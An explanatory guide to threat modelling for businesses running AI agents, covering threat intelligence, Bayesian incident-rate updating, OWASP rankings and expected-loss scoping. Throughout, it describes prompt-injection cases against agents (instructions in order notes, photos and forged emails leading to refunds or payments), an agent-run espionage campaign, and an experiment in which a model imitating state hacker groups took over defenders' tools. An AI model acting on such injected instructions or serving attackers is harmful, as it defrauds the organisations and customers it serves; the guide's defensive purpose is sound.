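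The team should also check whether it has already counted the attack. Verizon's data ends shortly before Anthropic announced the campaign, so the utilities' espionage figure may already include some of those break-ins. Only information that the older data could not contain, such as evidence that more attackers now work this way, would justify an increase.

Intelligence can also lower an estimate, but a lack of reported attacks is not enough. NIST lets a team mark an attack as not applicable if detailed intelligence indicates that no adversary is expected to use it, or if the organisation lacks the technology involved. Microsoft's repair of the EchoLeak flaw is a reason to stop worrying about that flaw, but little reason to lower the estimate for hostile email in general, because attackers change their methods to get around a defence, which NIST calls "threat shifting".

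### Commitment and resources

Teams can also rate the attacker in a report using the Generic Threat Matrix, which Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, published in 2007. The US Department of Energy's *Categorizing Threat* explains that most of the detailed information about the strongest attackers was classified, so officials could not share it with the utilities that needed it. With the matrix, they could tell a power company to prepare for a level 3 attacker without naming anyone.

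Three attributes describe the attacker's commitment. Intensity is how much they will risk, stealth is how well they keep secrets, and time is how long they can spend preparing. The resource attributes are the number of technical people, their knowledge, and their access, meaning their ability to get someone inside a restricted system. The table omits the column on knowledge of physical attacks.

| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical people | Computer knowledge | Access |
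|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium |
| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Low |
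| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low |

Sandia deliberately left motives and goals out of its matrix, so a team can't use it to judge whether an attacker is interested in water companies. NIST's targeting scale does cover this. The matrix's advantage is that people can check some of its entries. Two analysts are more likely to agree that an attacker spent months preparing than that the attacker's intent was "moderate".

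*Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) compares the matrix with the MITRE Corporation's method, described by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart. The matrix is easier for analysts to use because they choose from only eight profiles. But strengths rise and fall together in those profiles, while MITRE's examples include attackers who are strong in one respect and weak in another, such as a highly capable adversary with little intent.

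Mateski and colleagues also list the details of an incident that reveal each attribute. The dates of the first activity and of its discovery indicate intensity, stealth and time. Whether a phishing message went to one person or to thousands can help indicate stealth, time, knowledge and access. In the Salesloft case, an analyst can rate the attacker's time at weeks to months or longer from the gap between the first break-in and the thefts in August 2025, without knowing who the attacker was.

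Insiders fit the matrix badly. The building firm's administrator is one person with complete access to the assistant's configuration, but both levels for attackers who work in "ones" have low access, because Sandia assumed that bigger groups have more access. Sandia tells users to choose the most similar level when an attacker fits none, which would put the administrator at level 6 or 8 and understate the danger. A team can avoid this by using the six attributes without the levels.

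### From intelligence to tests in European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms identified by the authorities, including large banks, to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers use threat intelligence to attack a firm's working systems with the methods of attackers likely to target it. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) is the responsible authority for the most significant banks.

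The ECB uses a method called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming), which dates from May 2018 and was updated in January 2025 to align with DORA (ECB, 2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) divides a test into preparation, testing and closure, and the testing phase begins with threat intelligence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the legal rules for each phase.

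During preparation, the bank proposes which critical functions to test, and the authority approves the scope. An outside intelligence provider then studies the threats to the sector and to that bank, and writes a targeted threat intelligence report. The provider proposes scenarios with different attackers and methods that together cover every function in scope.

A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not. The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios. He or she must consider the provider's recommendations, the views of the authority's test managers, what the testers think is feasible, and the bank's size and risk. At most one scenario may anticipate an attack that nobody has yet reported. The authority approves the intelligence report, and the testers then attack for at least twelve weeks.

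Banks must repeat the exercise at least every three years, although the authority can ask for more or fewer tests. That interval is far too long for an agent that changes monthly. It would go through 36 versions between tests and about three during the twelve weeks of attacks, so the versions tested would be replaced before the bank had its results.

The types of attacker interested in payments and the functions worth protecting will probably be much the same next year, so the bank could review them only in the three-yearly intelligence report. The model, instructions and tools change quickly and need checking at every release. After a full test, the team can keep the attack steps as a script and replay them against each new version.

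For the invoice assistant, one script could send the false bank details from March's email, ask the assistant to pay that supplier, and check which account it uses. A replay covers only attacks somebody has already thought of, so the team also needs to write new scenarios when it adds a writer to the channel inventory or when a report describes an attack on a similar agent.

The allowance for one anticipated scenario suits agents well because confirmed thefts by prompt injection are still scarce, and a test based strictly on recorded attacks might leave injection out. A firm outside finance could follow the whole procedure on a small scale, with someone other than the agent's developers reading the intelligence and proposing scenarios.

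### What the reports leave out

Commercial intelligence vendors see little of what their rivals see. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading vendors' indicators, which are technical traces of an attacker, such as the internet addresses and files it uses. There was almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of indicators overlapped on average. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it about a month after the other.

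Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 indicators for the same group, and only 30 appear on both lists. The second vendor has found 3% of what the first found. If the two search independently, the second has probably found about 3% of all the group's indicators, which implies a total of roughly 33,000. That total is unreliable because vendors don't search independently and some indicators may be wrong. But the small overlap still suggests that a team with one subscription shouldn't conclude much when its vendor reports nothing.

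The gaps also follow a pattern. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) examined public reports by security companies and independent research centres. They found that the companies concentrate on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglect attacks on civil society groups, which can't afford expensive protection. They think commercial interest explains this, because a public report also works as advertising.

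So a human rights charity that deploys an agent may find few reports about attackers like its own, even if those attackers are active. It would do better to ask similar charities what they have seen. NIST rates that kind of evidence as "expected". The same incentive probably affects the furniture shop, because vendors gain little from publishing reports on customers who trick refund agents or on one company's dishonest clerk. Intelligence reports are therefore likely to raise the estimate for targeted outsiders more than the estimates for other attackers, regardless of how active each group is.

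According to *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026), there is currently little concrete intelligence about the agents that attackers are building for themselves. Fabian, writing as head of the Google teams that attack the company's own systems, predicts that ransomware gangs and other high-volume attackers will adopt agents first, because they can accept some clumsiness in return for speed. He expects highly targeted attackers to hesitate, since an unpredictable agent might expose access that took them months to get.

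GTG-1002, a spy who handed much of the work to an agent, is a counterexample to Fabian's prediction, but one case doesn't refute a prediction about what most spies will do. The campaign should still carry more weight than his expectations, because it is at least "anticipated" on NIST's scale and they are "predicted". His forecast that AI will make malicious agent skills easier to produce has firmer support, since a few accounts published most of the malicious skills on ClawHub.

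### When AI supplies the skill

An attacker's methods are now weaker evidence of their skill, because AI seems to have given attackers a wider range of known techniques. The median attacker in Verizon's 2026 data used or researched AI assistance for 15 documented techniques, and some did so for 40 or 50. AI seems to have given them few new techniques. In the median case of AI-assisted malware, 55 known examples already did the same job, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved techniques with one known example or none.

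Guru and colleagues found a similar median of 16 techniques from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic supplied some of its results to Verizon, so the two reports are not independent. A team that raised its estimate once for each report would count some of the same attackers twice.

Anthropic's researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the attacker's threat profile, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was no better a guide, since GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more.

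The tasks people gave Claude were more revealing. Two-thirds of the accounts used it to develop malware, which was a weak indicator of risk. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network), and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 across all accounts. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

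Anthropic accepts that better detection may explain part of that rise. The 832 accounts are also not a random sample of criminals, because the study included only those with enough detail to classify. The score measures how worrying a case of misuse is, not how often attacks succeed, so the weak correlation can't show that beginners with AI now break in as often as experts.

Criminals can also buy AI tools made for crime. Joyce (2025) reports in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, for Google's threat intelligence group, that this market matured during 2025 and made it easier for attackers with little skill or money to start. Fabian expects freely available models to match the hacking ability of August 2026's leading models within six to twelve months. Criminals could remove the safeguards from those models, and no developer could cut off their access.

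This undermines some of the assumptions in the Generic Threat Matrix. Sandia reasoned that one person or a handful could not have high knowledge, because they lack a research programme and colleagues to learn from. It also did not count skill bought from outside the group, and assumed that technology strengthens an attacker without changing their level. Under those rules, a beginner who rents a capable hacking agent stays at level 8.

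A team can record what the attacker can do with AI, regardless of what they know themselves. For the furniture shop, that could mean an opportunist who has a model rewrite each attempt, so that the hundredth is better worded than the first. The shop should raise the expected success rate for low-effort attacks, and perhaps the number of attempts. It has less reason to prepare for unusual methods, since most AI-assisted attackers use familiar ones. AI also doesn't give an outsider a job as an administrator or a contract to supply the tracking tool, so the shop can still use access to distinguish the archetypes when it can no longer use skill.

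Attackers' methods may also become less reliable evidence of their identity. Investigators often attribute an attack by comparing its techniques with those of known groups. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), one model, Claude Opus 4.6, played five state-linked groups from Russia, China and North Korea. Each version received a description of its group's habits and attacked one of two practice networks, where an AI defender had a 30-minute head start.

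In all ten runs on a business network, the attacker took over between two and twelve computers. In eight of them, it took control of Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing computers, and used it to issue commands. None of the descriptions of the groups the model was imitating had suggested this. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques in the business runs matched the imitated group's official profile. On a military network, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, whichever group the model was imitating.

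Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now operate like a state's hackers, and that attribution by technique is breaking down. The experiment supports a weaker claim. The model had instructions to imitate each group, so a fairly good match mostly shows that it followed its instructions. An investigator would also look at the attacker's servers, language and choice of victims. The shared Velociraptor trick is more persuasive evidence that attribution by technique is breaking down, because the model used it while imitating different groups, and real attackers who use the same model might come to resemble one another in the same way. The lead researchers' company, Alias Robotics, develops AI systems for the kind of work the experiment tested.

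Unreliable attribution harms teams that work with archetypes less than it harms investigators, because the teams' defences don't depend on knowing who the intruder is. Their estimates of how often break-ins will happen are more vulnerable to it. For example, a building firm might read a report that blames a foreign state for a break-in at another builder, based only on the methods used. The firm might conclude that spies have no interest in its invoices and leave its estimate unchanged. But if the intruder was a thief using the same AI agent that spies use, the firm is the kind of victim the thief would want next, and it should raise its estimate.

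## Updating on prior incidents

A team that has run an agent for a year also has its own incident history, which, unlike most threat intelligence, covers that team's agent, staff and customers. But this history is short, and many teams will have to decide what to infer from a single incident or none.

### What each kind of history can change

An incident is a successful attack, and a near miss is an attack that reached the agent but failed. Other organisations' incidents are weaker evidence than the team's own, because the team seldom knows how many similar organisations had none.

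| History | Example for the furniture shop | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Own incident | A fraudster gets a refund by writing instructions in an order note | The estimated rate |
| Near miss | Instructions hidden in a customer's photo mislead the agent, but the payment system happens to be down | The channel list, if nobody had listed photos |
| Another organisation's incident | A rival's agent pays out after reading a forged courier message | The belief that the attack is possible |

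The boundaries aren't strict. An incident of the shop's own can also reveal a missing channel, and so can a rival's.

The shop can calculate a rate from its own incidents because it knows how many it found and how long the agent has been running. It can't do this with incidents it reads about, because it doesn't know how many shops they were drawn from. News of three thefts at other shops shows that the attack works, but those could be three shops out of four or three out of 4,000. If 20 similar shops pooled complete records for a year and found six incidents, the average of 0.3 per shop would be a good starting rate.

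Near misses help to separate the number of attempts from the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the logs contain 39 failed attempts and one successful one, about one attempt in 40 succeeded. The team shouldn't count the 39 failures as incidents, but it should find out why they failed. A refund blocked by the payment limit shows that the limit works, but one that failed only because the payment system was down would otherwise have gone through.

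### The calculation

Suppose the shop starts with an estimate of 0.5 incidents a year by targeted external attackers. It must also decide how much weight to give the estimate, measured in years of its own records. A weight of two years means the estimate counts as much as two years of those records.

The usual method combines a Poisson distribution with a gamma distribution. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of incidents in a year when the average rate is known. The shop doesn't know the rate, so it uses the gamma distribution to describe how likely it considers each possible rate. Gamma(a, b) can be read as "a incidents in b years".

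1. Multiply the starting rate by its weight. Here 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the shop starts as if it had seen one incident in two years, which is Gamma(1, 2).
2. Add the incidents found since then to the first number.
3. Add the years observed to the second number.
4. Divide the first number by the second to get the new average rate.
5. Work out the chance of at least one incident next year, which is 1 − (b / (b + 1))^a.

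Three incidents in one year change the prior from Gamma(1, 2) to Gamma(4, 3). The expected rate is now 4/3, or about 1.33 incidents a year, and the chance of at least one incident next year is 1 − (3/4)^4, or about 68%.

| Record for the year | Distribution | Average rate | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | Gamma(1, 2) | 0.50 | 33% |
| No incidents | Gamma(1, 3) | 0.33 | 25% |
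| One incident | Gamma(2, 3) | 0.67 | 44% |
| Three incidents | Gamma(4, 3) | 1.33 | 68% |

The formula used earlier for breach data, 1 − e^(−r), treats the rate as known and would give 74% for a rate of 1.33. The formula in step 5 gives a slightly smaller answer because it allows for uncertainty in the rate.

The weight is a judgement, and it matters as much as the starting rate. The next table keeps the starting rate at 0.5 a year and changes only the weight.

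| Weight | Average after no incidents | Average after three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| Two years | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Ten years | 0.45 | 0.73 |

An initial estimate of the incident rate deserves more weight if it comes from many similar organisations than if it was guessed in a meeting. The team should choose the weight before it looks at the year's incidents, so that it can't pick whichever weight gives the answer it wanted.

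The Poisson distribution fits incidents that happen independently at a steady rate, but attacks on an agent often come in bursts. If one fraudster gets three refunds with the same order note, the shop has learned about only one attacker. It should count one campaign, which gives an average of 0.67 instead of 1.33, and separately record the losses from all three refunds. If the agent could issue refunds for only six months of the year, the shop should add 0.5 years in step 3.

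### Incidents that nobody noticed

The calculation so far treats a year without known incidents as a year without incidents. If the shop would notice only a quarter of successful attacks, a true rate of four a year would produce about one known incident a year, as many as perfect detection would produce in three months. The year without known incidents therefore counts as 0.25 years of observation, which gives Gamma(1, 2.25), with an average of 0.44 instead of 0.33. Three known incidents in the same year would give Gamma(4, 2.25), with an average of 1.78.

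The shop can estimate the share of attacks it notices by running test attacks without warning the staff who review refunds. If they notice five out of 20, the best estimate is 25%, but with so few tests the true share could be from about 9% to 49%. This uncertainty matters little after a quiet year, because the average would still be between 0.40 and 0.48. The share also differs between archetypes, since a customer seeking attention is easier to notice than an employee who approves a friend's returns.

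Breach data leaves out the breaches nobody noticed, so if a team takes its starting rate from that data and corrects only its own records for missed incidents, the starting rate will be too low. If the rate of noticed incidents is 0.5 a year and the team notices a quarter of all incidents, the starting rate for all incidents is 2 a year. Alternatively, the team can do the whole calculation with noticed incidents and divide the result by the share it notices.

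A team with no starting rate can use the rule of three. If it sees no incidents in t years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / t a year. For one year without incidents, the limit is about three a year. A rate of three would produce such a year about 5% of the time (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05), and statisticians conventionally rule out only rates that make the result less likely than that. If the team notices only a quarter of incidents, the limit rises to about twelve a year.

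With the shop's starting estimate, the corresponding limit after a year with no incidents and perfect detection drops from three a year to about one. The starting estimate accounts for the whole difference, so a shop that reports the lower figure is relying mostly on what it believed before the agent had any history.

### How OWASP combined votes and records

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) combined judgement with incident records to rank security risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs) for its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*. Earlier editions based the order on practitioners' judgement alone. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that for the 2026 edition OWASP gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. OWASP built classifiers to read the records and found that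 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

The vote kept about 75% of the weight and the records got 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. The table shows where the vote and the records agreed and disagreed.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote and records |
|---|---|---|---|
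| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Top of the vote; outside the top ten on records alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (a system has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use runs up costs or blocks the service) | 10 | 6 | Practitioners drove the rise |
| Misinformation (false output that people or software act on) | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote; near the top of the records |

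With these weights, records can move a risk up or down but can hardly displace one that voters strongly favour. Suppose each risk got one score from 0 to 10 from the vote and another from the records. A risk with 10 from the vote and 0 from the records would end up with 7.5, while one with 2 and 9 would end up with 3.75. Prompt injection therefore ranks first almost entirely because of the vote.

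OWASP's fixed weights also differ from the furniture shop's calculation, in which the shop's own records gain weight as they accumulate, from a third after one year to three-quarters after six. That is sensible for a shop that counts its incidents consistently. But more records from a biased source don't remove the bias, so OWASP had good reason to cap their influence. The coverage of the list describes no test of whether 25% is the right cap.

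### Why prompt injection nearly vanished from the records

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining that few clean successes reach a public database because teams fight injection so hard. The project leads call this a "defense effect". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security testing, goes further, taking the low count as proof that defences are working.

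A low count of recorded successful attacks doesn't prove that defences are excellent, because the count would also be low if hardly anyone attacked or if victims didn't report attacks.

How people classify the incident records could produce the same gap. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes an OWASP diagram that arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds entry points, such as prompt injection and the supply chain. The middle ring holds weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre holds final effects, including information disclosure and misinformation. Suppose an injected email makes an assistant leak customer records. Whoever writes the report will know about the leak but may never find the email, so a classifier would probably choose information disclosure rather than prompt injection.

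Some risks also belong in more than one ring. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a developer's guide in Chinese, notes that OWASP draws the middle ring with dashed lines for this reason. Excessive agency, for example, usually amplifies an attack but can also be where one starts. If each record is counted under only one heading, the totals will depend on which stage of the attack the heading describes.

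Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the records show what has caused harm. A practitioner might reasonably rank a rare but devastating attack above a common, minor one.

A team can look for signs of each explanation in its own systems.

| Possible reason for the low count | What the team would find |
|---|---|
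| Defences stop most injections | Many blocked attempts and few successes |
| Reports name the effect and miss the entry point | Leaks or false payments that turn out to have begun with an injection |
| Victims don't notice | Test injections that succeed without raising an alert |
| Few people try | Few attempts, in logs that do catch test injections |

The team should keep paying for its defences if they are stopping attacks, but the money might do more good elsewhere if few people are attempting them. A team that sees no attempts in its log should run the test injections before concluding that few people try, because the log would also be empty if it failed to record attacks.

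Mend.io, another security vendor, gives a different cause for the gap on misinformation in its post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. It argues that practitioners think mainly about attackers, while in many of the recorded failures there was no attacker, and a model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. Mend.io also calls these the most expensive failures, but a count of incidents doesn't show what each one cost. The argument about attackers is more convincing, since OWASP's sources include a database of AI harms in general. A team choosing which attackers to defend against should leave these failures out of its attack rates, as it does with its own agent's mistakes.

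The ranking can't be used to estimate a rate for any archetype because it sorts incidents by type of weakness, and a bored customer, a determined fraudster, a vendor and a clerk can all use prompt injection. Help Net Security explains that OWASP also restricts the list to models that are one component of an application. OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers models with tools, memory and effects on other systems, including the furniture shop's agent.

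### What public collections count

Public collections of incidents often count more than attacks in their totals. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open collection, accepts real attacks and misuse, published software flaws, attacks demonstrated by researchers, and findings from testers. It also includes one entry for every probe in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, although a probe is a type of test and not an event.

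A flaw can be published without anyone having exploited it. The collection draws on a 56-keyword search of CVE, a public catalogue of flaws in widely used software. Nobody would create a CVE entry for a badly worded instruction in one shop's returns agent. The collection will therefore tend to overstate problems in common software and miss problems in how individual organisations set up their agents.

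Its rules for removing duplicates introduce further errors. They merge entries that share a CVE number, so a hundred thefts through the same flaw could count as one incident. Two reports of one theft could still count as two if their titles and links differ enough. A merged entry keeps the highest severity rating among the originals, which pushes severity upwards.

These choices are reasonable for a reference work, whose readers want to find every known attack method, but they make the total unsuitable for calculating an incident rate. No collection of this kind could provide a rate anyway, because nobody knows how many agents were running without an incident.

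The published summary of the collection's fields lists the attack method, the affected product, the effect, the severity and the dates, but no field for the attacker. A reader can therefore select every prompt injection from 2026 but not every attack by an employee. The collection labels entries as real-world, research, red-team and so on, so a team can start by keeping only the real-world ones. It then has to open the linked reports and record who acted and through which channel, writing "unknown" where a report omits either. If 30 of 50 relevant reports don't identify the attacker, the other 20 may not be representative of all 50, because some attackers are easier to identify than others.

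Every entry also needs a public web link. Malicious add-ons on an open marketplace easily meet this condition, since any researcher can download them and publish the results. If an employer quietly dismisses a dishonest clerk, there is nothing to link to. Counting archetypes in the collection would therefore make vendors look like more frequent attackers than insiders, even if both attacked equally often.

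A team gets more from such a collection by comparing it with the channel inventory. One well-documented theft through uploaded photos is enough reason for the furniture shop to check whether its agent reads photos, however many similar thefts went unrecorded.

### Reacting too strongly to the last incident

People who have just dealt with an attack tend to expect another of the same kind. With the shop's starting estimate, though, one incident raises the chance of at least one next year only from 33% to 44%. That increase justifies reviewing the defences, but hardly moving the whole budget.

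The limit disappears when the starting rate is very low and is given little weight. Suppose a retailer starts with an insider rate of 0.1% a year, about the most that breach data supports, and then catches one thief over the next year. If the starting rate has a weight of two years, the new average is 1.002 / 3, or 33% a year. If it has a weight of 500 years, which might represent 500 similar retailers observed for a year, the new average is 1.5 / 501, or 0.3% a year.

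The two answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred because they assume different amounts of variation between retailers. With the short weight, the theft is strong evidence that this retailer is unusually exposed, whereas with the long one the retailer was probably unlucky. The formula can't determine which assumption is right, but investigating the theft might. The higher figure is closer to the truth if the thief used an arrangement that few other retailers have, such as letting any of 300 employees edit the agent's instructions. The lower figure is closer if the thief had access that every retailer must give somebody.

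People search harder after an incident, so they may find more attacks even if the true rate hasn't changed. Suppose the true rate is four a year and the shop notices a quarter of them, so it typically finds one. After that incident it reviews its logs properly and notices three-quarters, so it finds three the following year. The correction for unnoticed incidents accounts for this, because one incident in 0.25 years and three in 0.75 years both give a rate of four a year. The team can make this correction later only if it records when its monitoring changed.

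An incident should change the estimate only for the archetype responsible. A theft by an outsider is weak evidence of whether the shop's staff are honest. The theft may still reveal a weakness that other archetypes could use, and the shop should record that weakness in the channel inventory.

### When a repair should lower the estimate

After an incident, the team usually fixes the weakness and wants to lower its estimate of the risk. The fix makes attacks by that route less likely to succeed, but attackers may switch to another route, so past incidents should stay in the record.

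Suppose the shop's three incidents gave it a rate of 1.33 a year, and two of them came through order notes. That assigns about 0.89 a year to the notes and 0.44 to other routes. If a repair stops 80% of the attacks through notes, but half of the people it stops succeed through the chat window instead, the new rate is:

1.33 − 0.89 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.98

The rate falls by about a quarter, even though the repair works well on the route it covers. It would fall to 0.44 only if the repair were perfect and nobody switched routes.

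How far to lower an estimate after a repair also depends on the type of repair. A better-trained model or a new filter makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs. Its effect may also fade. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, said that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when it happens. If the shop stops the agent from reading order notes at all, it can lower its estimate for that route to almost zero. If it cuts the refund limit from £200 to £50, each successful attack costs less, but attacks may succeed as often as before. The shop should then lower its estimate of losses but keep its estimate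 of the incident rate the same.

Before lowering the rate, the team should repeat the original attack on the repaired agent, with several changes of wording. The team needs many attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. By the rule of three, if 30 attempts all fail, the true chance of success could still be about 10%, and it takes about 300 attempts without a success to bring that limit down to 1%. The result holds only for the version tested, so after a change of model or instructions, the team should restore the old rate until the agent passes again.

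## Deciding who is in scope and recording it

The team now has a list of the attacker archetypes that can reach the agent and a rough estimate of how often each would succeed. To decide which are in scope, it also needs to know what a successful attack would cost and how much the organisation will spend to prevent one. The team works through five steps for the archetypes on this list.

1. Put in scope every archetype that a law, a regulator or a contract requires the organisation to defend against.
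2. For each of the others, calculate the expected yearly loss: attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss from one success.
3. Repeat the calculation with high and low values for the uncertain inputs.
4. Compare the results with a threshold. An archetype is in scope if the whole range is above it and out if the whole range is below it. If the range spans the threshold, other considerations have to decide.
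5. If the answer depends on something that could change, mark the archetype as conditional and write down the condition.

### A retailer's customer-service agent

Suppose an American retailer sells kitchen equipment to restaurants and hotels. Its agent answers customers by chat and email, issues credits of up to $500, and can look up customers' contracts and bank details. It runs on a rented model and gets delivery quotes from a shipping company's tool. Four employees can edit its instructions.

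One customer, a hotel chain, has a contract that requires the retailer to protect the chain's bank details from misuse by the retailer's own staff. Insiders are therefore in scope at the first step, whatever the result of the calculation would be.

The retailer expects 200 opportunistic attempts a year, of which 1% succeed and cost $500 each. It expects one targeted attempt every twenty years, with a 30% chance of success and a loss of $4 million if it succeeds.

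- Opportunistic: 200 × 0.01 × $500 = $1,000 a year
- Targeted: 0.05 × 0.30 × $4,000,000 = $60,000 a year

Opportunists make 4,000 times as many attempts as targeted attackers but cost a sixtieth as much. The incident rate for targeted attackers is 1.5% a year, close to the 1.4% estimated from breach data for a retailer. A team that has only an incident rate can multiply it directly by the loss per incident.

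The estimate of an attacker's chance of success should leave out any defence that the organisation might drop because of the scoping decision. Suppose a second person already approves every request for bank details, which cuts the targeted attacker's chance from 30% to 3%. The expected loss falls to $6,000, and the team declares the archetype out of scope. A year later, someone removes the approval step to save time, since it protects against nobody on the list, and the expected loss returns to $60,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency warns nuclear authorities about this mistake in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), and tells them to ignore existing security when they judge what an attacker could do.

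The loss should include the stolen money, the cost of investigating and notifying customers, lost business, and harm to other people. If a thief empties a restaurant's bank account, the loss may not appear in the retailer's own books, and a calculation based on them would understate the damage.

The threshold comes from the cost of defending. If defences and tests against targeted attackers cost $30,000 a year and prevent 60% of the loss, they break even when the expected annual loss is $30,000 / 0.6, or $50,000. The retailer uses this figure for every archetype because it expects similar costs for each. If the costs differed greatly, each archetype would need its own threshold. The retailer can still use free defences against archetypes below the threshold, such as a filter included with its model.

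### When the range spans the threshold

The estimate of 0.05 targeted attempts a year is weak. If the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.2, the expected loss runs from $6,000 to $240,000, which is too wide a range to tell whether it exceeds the $50,000 threshold. The break-even rate is about 0.042 attempts a year, or one every 24 years. No evidence available to a retailer could distinguish that from the estimated rate of one every 20 years.

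The team should then ask whether the organisation could survive the loss. A 1.5% annual chance of losing $4 million has the same expected loss as a $60,000 bill every year. A company with $3 million in reserves could pay the bills but might not survive the theft. The chance of at least one successful attack within five years is about 7% on the central estimate, 26% on the high estimate and under 1% on the low estimate. If the loss would ruin the company, the archetype belongs in scope unless the owners would accept a 26% chance of a successful attack within five years.

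A company that could survive the loss may be able to avoid the question by changing the agent. If the retailer stopped the agent from looking up bank details, and this cut the loss from $4 million to $400,000, the range would fall to between $600 and $24,000, which is entirely below the threshold.

More research can also help, but only on inputs that could move the result across the threshold. Suppose 30 similar retailers saw no targeted attempts in three years. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 3 / 90, or 0.033 a year, which gives an expected loss of at most about $40,000. That would be enough to decide if the retailers would have noticed failed attempts, but it is doubtful that they would.

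If the case is still open, the team can compare the two possible mistakes.

| True rate of attempts | Loss prevented per year | Cost of defences | Net result of defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $3,600 | $30,000 | $26,400 wasted |
| 0.2 | $144,000 | $30,000 | $114,000 saved |

If these are the only two possible rates, defending against this attacker is worthwhile on average when the higher rate has at least a 19% chance of being right. Uncertainty about the rate is therefore a reason to include the attacker.

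The IAEA similarly suggests a detailed threat statement even for less dangerous sites if the data are too uncertain or a highly capable group's intentions are unknown. It adds that planning for stronger attackers when designing a new facility may cost less than upgrading it later. This argument is weaker for AI agents because software is easier to change than a physical facility.

The retailer has $3 million in reserves and needs the agent to look up bank details, so it puts targeted attackers in scope.

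### Do the numbers give false precision?

Multiplying three guesses produces a figure that looks more reliable than it is. To avoid this, many teams rate likelihood and severity as low, medium or high and read the priority from a grid called a risk matrix. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues that the grid has worse problems. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller risk higher.

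Both errors appear if the retailer scores each attacker from 1 to 3 on likelihood and severity, then multiplies the two scores. Suppose likelihood is high above one successful attack a year and low below 0.1, and severity is high for a loss over $1 million and low for one under $10,000.

| Attack | Successes per year | Loss each | Matrix score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist wins a $500 credit | 2 | $500 | 3 × 1 = 3 | $1,000 |
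| Opportunist wins a $12,000 credit, if the limit were higher | 2 | $12,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | $24,000 |
| Targeted theft | 0.015 | $4 million | 1 × 3 = 3 | $60,000 |

The first and last rows get the same score although their expected losses differ by a factor of sixty. The middle row scores twice as high as the targeted theft, but its expected loss is less than half as large. Cox finds that matrices can lead to worse-than-random decisions when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Attacks on agents often fit that description, with common low-effort tricks and rare, patient thefts.

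*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with the method and recommends fully quantitative analysis instead. Neither author's argument makes a guess of 0.05 attempts a year more accurate. But a manager can see from the range "$6,000 to $240,000" how little the team knows, which a rating of "medium" would hide. The objection about false precision is valid against a team that reports only $60,000.

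### When defending against one attacker covers another

A team can save money if the defences against a strong attacker also stop a weaker one. This works when both attackers use the same channel and want the agent to do the same thing. If the furniture shop's agent withstands a fraudster who keeps rewriting instructions in order notes, it should also withstand a customer who pastes a stock phrase there.

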